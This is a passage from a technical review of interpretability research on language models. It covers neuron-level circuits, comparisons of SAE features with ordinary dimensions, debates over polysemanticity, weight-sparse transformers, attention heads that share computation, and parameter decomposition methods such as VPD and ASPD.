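The main experiment uses the agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. For each of the benchmark's four sentence types, the researchers scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts and kept those with the highest scores. They then tested the resulting circuit on 40 held-out pairs, setting everything outside it to its average value. They also measured completeness, defined here as the share of performance that remains when only the circuit is ablated, so 0 is best. This is simpler than the test Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, in which they removed many different subsets of the circuit.

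With integrated gradients, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs that performed equally well, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, the gradient estimate that treats nonlinear parts of the model as constants, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAEs. If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include error terms as nodes. Activations also outperformed outputs in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and in Llama when neurons were scored without paired prompts.

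These circuits are complex even with only 200 neurons. All their nodes are MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running but their contribution isn't part of the circuit's description. There are also many connections between neurons. When the researchers pruned the edges among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. Reading through that many connections would take far longer than reading descriptions of 200 neurons, which someone could do in an afternoon.

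### Dallas, Texas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated the city, state and capital example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, tracing selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups that match the feature groups in Haiku: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

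Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes were consistent with the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

The match with Haiku is striking, but the researchers already knew which groups to look for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. Their test of a single "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it covers all 50 questions. For most questions, scaling this neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Neither test involved predicting a specific new answer, as the swap of Texas for California in Haiku did.

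### SAE features against ordinary dimensions

Besides its circuit track, the MIB benchmark has a track that compares methods for locating causal variables. A researcher names a variable, and a method must find the part of a hidden vector that holds it. Mueller and colleagues score the methods by interchange interventions. Suppose the right choice is third in one multiple-choice question and first in another. If a method has found where the model stores the position of the right choice, copying that part of the vector from the model's run on the second question into its run on the first should make the model give the letter of the first choice.

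Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions for each variable. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask that selects from a fixed set of units, either the vector's ordinary dimensions or the features of a published SAE. As a baseline, they swapped the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 8B that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

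| Variable | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, questions about colours | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right choice, easy science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in two-digit addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features had a lower average score than ordinary dimensions in all 16 comparisons across Llama and Gemma-2 2B. When Mueller and colleagues compared each method's best layer instead of its average, SAE features scored higher in three of the 16, each time by one point.

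Mueller and colleagues call these dimensions "neurons", but most are coordinates of the residual stream, so the result is only weak evidence about MLP neurons. It is still a poor result for SAEs, since researchers don't generally expect each of those coordinates to be meaningful. The mask can probably still do well by choosing many coordinates that together cover the right subspace. The task also suits methods that learn from labelled examples. The benchmark doesn't test whether SAEs can suggest variables researchers hadn't thought of, which is a common use for them.

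### Whether each neuron has one meaning

Defenders of learned features can accept the 200-neuron result and still reject neurons as units. A circuit can be sparse, with few neurons mattering for one task, even if those neurons play different roles on other text. For example, a neuron might respond both to plural subjects and to the names of chemicals. Agreement prompts vary only the number of the subject, so experiments on that task alone would make the neuron look like a plural detector and couldn't reveal its response to chemical names.

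The case for features rests on evidence about whole texts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and described features that had specific causal effects but matched no single neuron. A rater scored how interpretable neurons and features were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12.

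Some neurons in the agreement circuits have mixed roles. Arora and colleagues describe one in layer 30 that is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural forms in other languages. A third has a clearer role and responds to plural nouns in several languages. They argue that SAE features have similar problems, since training can split one concept across several features or leave gaps in what a feature covers.

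Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. It treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the number depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. By this method, the layer-30 neuron above could count as two clean poles.

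Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

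It isn't clear that this sparsity makes large models easier to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the absolute number rose about twentyfold.

Part of the disagreement is about where to look for a neuron's meaning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of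 sampled cases or fewer. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, for example through its positive and negative activations.

Neurons can be useful even if it is unsettled whether attribution methods find the right circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

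### Every subset of twelve neurons

Even if every neuron in a circuit were easy to interpret, other neurons might do the same job. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used an example from Cammarata's essay. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model should answer "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made it answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons had little effect. To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz selected groups of twelve neurons in smaller models. A group of twelve has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz tested every one.

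The first experiment shows that a random control can be misleading. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and chose twelve neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing these neurons cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons also reduced the margin on rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by about 0%.

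The two ablations disagree because the neurons are nearly constant. Their activations typically had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from their average on other questions by only 0.12. Zero ablation removes a steady signal that the model relies on, whereas resampling replaces it with nearly the same signal. The group matters to the answer, but there is no sign that it carries information about Paris or Stockholm. Arora and colleagues had a similar problem when they traced the Dallas circuit with zero as the baseline. Twelve neurons that were always active appeared at many positions in every dataset, and the researchers excluded them by hand.

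The second experiment used two-step questions, like the one about *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". Yavuz copied the activations of twelve neurons from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the full question. An answer counts as flipped when the model prefers the intermediate answer to the final one.

| Model | Questions flipped by all twelve neurons | Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each suffice | Smallest subset that suffices |
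|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the logits of the final and intermediate answers in the untouched run. In 13 of the 15 cases where the gap was below 4, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. The same was true in only 4 of the 13 cases where the gap was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and describes the finding as exploratory.

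Simple arithmetic could explain much of this pattern. Suppose each of the twelve neurons lowers the gap by 0.5. If the gap starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If it starts at 4, a flip takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. The measured effects did roughly add up, although a subset's effect was on average somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Separate subsets may therefore be parts of one distributed signal, each large enough to flip the answer, rather than backup mechanisms like those in the IOI circuit.

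This time, resampling values from a different two-step question cut the gap by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for values from the matching first-step question. Roughly half of the matching question's effect therefore seems to come from disrupting the right answer, which doesn't require any information about Simba. Still, each group worked mainly on its own question. When Yavuz used a group on another question, with values from that question's own first step, it cut the gap by only 9% to 18%.

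The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and it changes neurons only at the last token. Yavuz also notes that the subsets are minimal only within the twelve chosen neurons. Neurons outside this group might flip the answer too, so there could be more alternatives.

### Models trained with mostly zero weights

Researchers can train a model whose neurons have few connections instead of searching an ordinary model for a readable circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (coordinates) of the residual stream.

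They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at a target level, and they fixed all other nodes at their average values. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one channel that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a single nonzero weight. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

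The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer produces one signal that marks any quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quotation mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit needs no learned substitute or error node.

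A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which suggests that the model will wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment beforehand. These tests are better evidence than a faithfulness score because they use the circuit to predict errors in the complete model.

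For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes circuits clearer but lowers capability. Larger models improve this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Harder tasks also gave messier circuits, in which a concept is spread across several nodes that also have other functions.

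It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary dense models. Dense models of similar capability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an existing dense one. They changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. A direction found in the sparse model can therefore control the dense one, but the training rewarded agreement between the two, and the dense model could still reach its answers by other steps.

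Weight-sparse and dense models differ more clearly in their individual connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights have describable roles. Many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models did, far more than in dense models, including Pythia-70M. This fits the agreement circuits in Llama, where 200 neurons were enough but there were about 100,000 connections between neurons.

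## Computations spread across attention heads

Arora and colleagues traced circuits of neurons, leaving the attention heads running but not describing them. Attention layers have no neurons, so researchers usually treat each head as one unit. There is now good evidence that many heads do several unrelated jobs, and weaker evidence that several heads can share one job. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire proposed using units found by dividing a model's weights instead of its activations. Such a unit can extend across all the heads in a layer.

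### One head with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concatenated the output vectors of the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the result to find learned features. Depending on the layer, an average of 3 to 21 features were active at a time, and the SAEs preserved 76% to 99% of the performance that zeroing the layer would remove. They judged about 80% of a random sample of features to be interpretable.

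Because the heads' vectors sit side by side, each feature's direction $d_i$ splits into one slice per head. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

For each of the model's 144 heads, the researchers examined the ten features in which that head had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs. This estimate depends on human judgement about which features are related.

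The SAE features of L10H2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and helps to complete the random characters at the end of a web address. The researchers checked this without the SAE by ablating each head in layer 10 separately, and removing L10H2 hurt performance on both tasks the most. Wang and colleagues had already listed this head as a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, which may be a third role.

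Features also revealed differences between heads that looked redundant. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but L5H5 continues repeated text even when only one earlier token matches, while L5H1 usually needs at least two. When the researchers altered real text so that only one token still matched, L5H1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

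The SAEs also helped to explain how the induction heads in the IOI circuit signal the position of the repeated name, which Wang and colleagues had left open. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the signal records whether the name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John". Kissane and colleagues tested this by noising the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name. Values from prompts with different names and added filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. Values from prompts that only changed "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The signal therefore depends on both the word "and" and the order of the names.

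### One job shared by several heads

Researchers at Anthropic looked for features that draw on more than one head. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from 2025, describe a multi-token transcoder, which imitates an attention layer with learned features that can move between tokens. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the patterns of the layer's heads. If $f_i(x_s)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at an earlier token $s$, and $A^h_{t,s}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from token $t$ to token $s$, the feature delivers to token $t$ the amount

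$$\sum_s \Big(\sum_h c_{i,h}\,A^h_{t,s}\Big) f_i(x_s)$$

where the weights $c_{i,h}$ are learned and can be negative. Suppose one head divides its attention equally between a name and a comma, and another divides its attention equally between the same comma and the first word of the text. With weights of 1 and −1, the comma cancels out. If the feature isn't active on the first word, it carries information only from the name, which neither head does alone.

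Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer model, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one attention head. To reach the same error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence that computations are spread over heads. We would expect the restricted version to do somewhat worse in any case, so the evidence is the size of the gap.

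They also found signs of sharing between layers. An SAE trained jointly on the values that heads in layers 4 and 10 read from each token needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error. This is weaker evidence of a shared computation, because if the same information is still in the residual stream at both layers, separate SAEs each use active features to represent it, even if the two layers use it independently.

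### Why attention patterns are hard to decompose

These methods, like attribution graphs, don't explain why heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where the interesting step is selecting which answer to attend to.

An MLP neuron reads the vector at one position. An attention score depends on two positions, because it multiplies a query from the current token $t$ by a key from an earlier token $s$:

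$$\text{score}(t, s) = (W_Q x_t)^\top (W_K x_s) = x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s$$

If each of the two vectors is a sum of 50 active features, the score for this one pair of tokens is a sum of 2,500 terms. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so the attention on one token also depends on the scores of all the others.

Anthropic's proposed solution, QK diagonalisation, learns matched pairs of query and key features and lets each query feature interact only with its partner. A hundred pairs would contribute 100 terms instead of 10,000. The method was still experimental in the 2025 update.

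### Splitting the weights into removable pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviate to VPD. It builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier method that researchers had tried mainly on toy models. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

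$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece is a rank-one matrix that measures how much of its input lies along the direction $v_c$ and writes that amount of $u_c$ to its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition. The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one matrix, so a single piece can contribute to the queries of several heads.

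A second network, trained alongside the pieces, takes the model's activations as input and gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay, while one with an importance of 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the model's output probabilities. It picks some of these numbers at random and uses gradient ascent on the others to search for the combination that changes those probabilities most.

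A two-piece example shows why this is stricter than removing everything unimportant at once. Suppose that on one prompt piece A adds 3 to the logit difference, piece B subtracts 3, and the rest of the model contributes 2. The result is

$$2 + 3m_A - 3m_B$$

The logit difference is 2 whether A and B are both present or both removed. An ordinary faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit together, so it would give a perfect score to a circuit that omits both. But removing only A gives −1, which reverses the answer, and removing only B gives 5. Gradient ascent finds the removal of A alone, so VPD has to mark A as important. It also has to mark B as important to protect against partial removals in the other direction.

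Training can also change the pieces. If A and B belong to the same matrix, read the same direction and write opposite vectors, they sum to zero. VPD can then remove both, which a test on fixed heads can't do.

The strict requirement also discourages memorisation. Without it, a method could create a separate piece for every training example, mark only that piece as important, and reproduce the model's outputs with what is in effect a lookup table. Under VPD, the pieces made for other examples may be switched on at any time, which would spoil the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that allowing up to eight times as many pieces didn't increase the number VPD used. Transcoders, by contrast, split their features into narrower ones when given larger dictionaries.

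### Results on a four-layer model

The researchers applied VPD to a language model they had trained themselves, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were ever used. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token.

| What remains of the model | Loss | Share of training after which the original model had this loss |
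|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last row is the hardest test of a short explanation. The loss rises by only 0.23, but the reduced model performs no better than the original did after about an eighth of its training. The 205 pieces therefore capture what the model learned early but miss much of what it learned later.

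Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with single-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. At the same level of sparsity, VPD damaged the model less, however they counted active parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer's activations. When both methods were trained for the same goal, VPD's advantage disappeared, although it still held up better than transcoders when tested on a goal they weren't trained for. These results suggest that VPD is about as efficient as transcoders for MLP layers, and it also works on attention.

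VPD did less well on the test it was designed for. The table shows how much the model's output probabilities changed, measured by KL divergence, when gradient ascent had more steps to find a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 would result if the probability of a token the model was certain of fell to about 44%. At 160 steps or more, the output is unrelated to the original. The claim that the other pieces can be removed in any combination is therefore false for this decomposition, though it holds reasonably well for random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because a thorough search can add up small amounts of noise from parts the model isn't using. They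 say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Attention to the previous token

VPD makes the query-key product more manageable. For head $h$, ignoring the adjustment for distance between tokens, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_{Q,c}^\top x_t)\,\big(u_{Q,c}^{h\,\top} u_{K,c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{K,c'}^\top x_s)$$

The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces, and only the middle factor depends on the head. The second of the model's four attention layers uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so each score has at most 720 terms.

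One pair, made up of a query piece and a key piece, accounts for most of this layer's attention to recent tokens. The query piece was important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. The pair is strongest in one head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but it also has a large effect in others. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution on example prompts, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. These heads may share a rule for where to attend, but they seemed to read mostly different information from those tokens.

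Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and a matching key piece responds to the word "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", though they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This pair acts mainly in one head and slightly in a second, so VPD doesn't spread every computation across the whole layer.

However, VPD's sparsity penalty favours sharing pieces across heads, because one piece that serves six heads adds less to the penalty than six pieces that serve one head each. If six separate mechanisms were active on every token, the penalty would do little to keep them apart. A reply under the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would have trouble separating circuits that are all in use at every position. The previous-token pair is active almost everywhere, so this limitation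 is relevant to it. The ablation is good evidence that the pair controls attention in several heads, but weaker evidence that the model learned it as one mechanism.

### Six pieces or 150

The researchers also searched for circuits of pieces that explain a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with only the chosen pieces switched on, which resembles an ordinary circuit search, kept 6 pieces. Pruning with random and worst-case removals kept 150.

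| Treatment of the pieces outside the circuit | Probability of "her", 6 pieces | Probability of "her", 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Worst combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to understand. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward through the last attention layer, and another detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicted "her" for "The lady lost". It would be excellent by the usual standards, but the right combination of parts of the model outside it overrides it completely. According to the announcement, this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, because they don't test against worst-case removals.

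The doubt is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove that the larger circuit is right. The search that found the larger circuit rewarded robustness, so that circuit was bound to do better on that test. The worst combinations are also altered versions of the model that never run in normal use. When everything else is removed, both circuits predict "her" much more confidently than the intact model does, so both leave out whatever normally makes other words more likely. The best evidence for the first path comes from the full model, where removing a single attention piece on that path changed the top prediction to "his".

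### Editing emoticons by hand

If a piece has a known function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in an MLP layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

The edit worked but had some side effects. The researchers also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights, to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this task because the model had pieces devoted to emoticons. The result supports their account of when the piece is active, but it provides little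 evidence about what the piece originally wrote, since the edit changed that.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, takes a similar approach. It found that fine-tuning worked better when limited to a single piece whose description mentioned only German.

### Dependence on the training choices

VPD's training objective has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output under random and worst-case removals, one penalises the number of important pieces, one penalises pieces that are important too often, and one keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small. Weighting these terms differently could produce different pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues added the frequency penalty partly because some pieces had combined two unrelated computations, and they aren't confident that their choice of terms is the best. They describe pieces that meet all their criteria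 only as strong candidates for the model's mechanisms.

A mechanism may also consist of several pieces in different matrices, which have to be grouped in a separate step, and there is more than one way to group them. In Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouping pieces that are active together worked better than using a measure based on output gradients, in networks with published mechanisms. Mayner had expected the gradient-based measure to work best.

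### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report evidence against the announcement's claim that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. They trained VPD on one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with a transcoder and with their own method, ASPD, which ties each piece of the weights to a learned activation feature. A judge model had to pick out which one of five texts did not activate a given piece, a task where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

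| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

In the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than chance, even when the researchers ignored pieces of low importance. Removing VPD pieces to change a chosen feature was also no more precise than removing random pieces. A rival team ran these tests and had to choose VPD's settings for each model. The team also decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the whole model together. The results show that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but better tuning might help.

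ASPD scales better partly because it trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, without requiring that they add up to the original weights or that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. It therefore lacks the protection against pieces that cancel each other out, which distinguishes VPD from an ordinary faithfulness test.

Cao and colleagues also used ASPD to divide all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces, and examined the IOI circuit. They found pieces for repeated names in L3H0 and for induction in L5H5, both of which feed the S-inhibition head L8H6. Removing one query piece and one key piece from L8H6 greatly weakened its attention to the repeated name. These results add detail about heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, but they don't test whether the computation is also spread over other heads, because Cao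 and colleagues looked inside the known ones. Some pieces were still too general, such as one in L5H5 that marks the token after any name, although the IOI task needs the token after "John".
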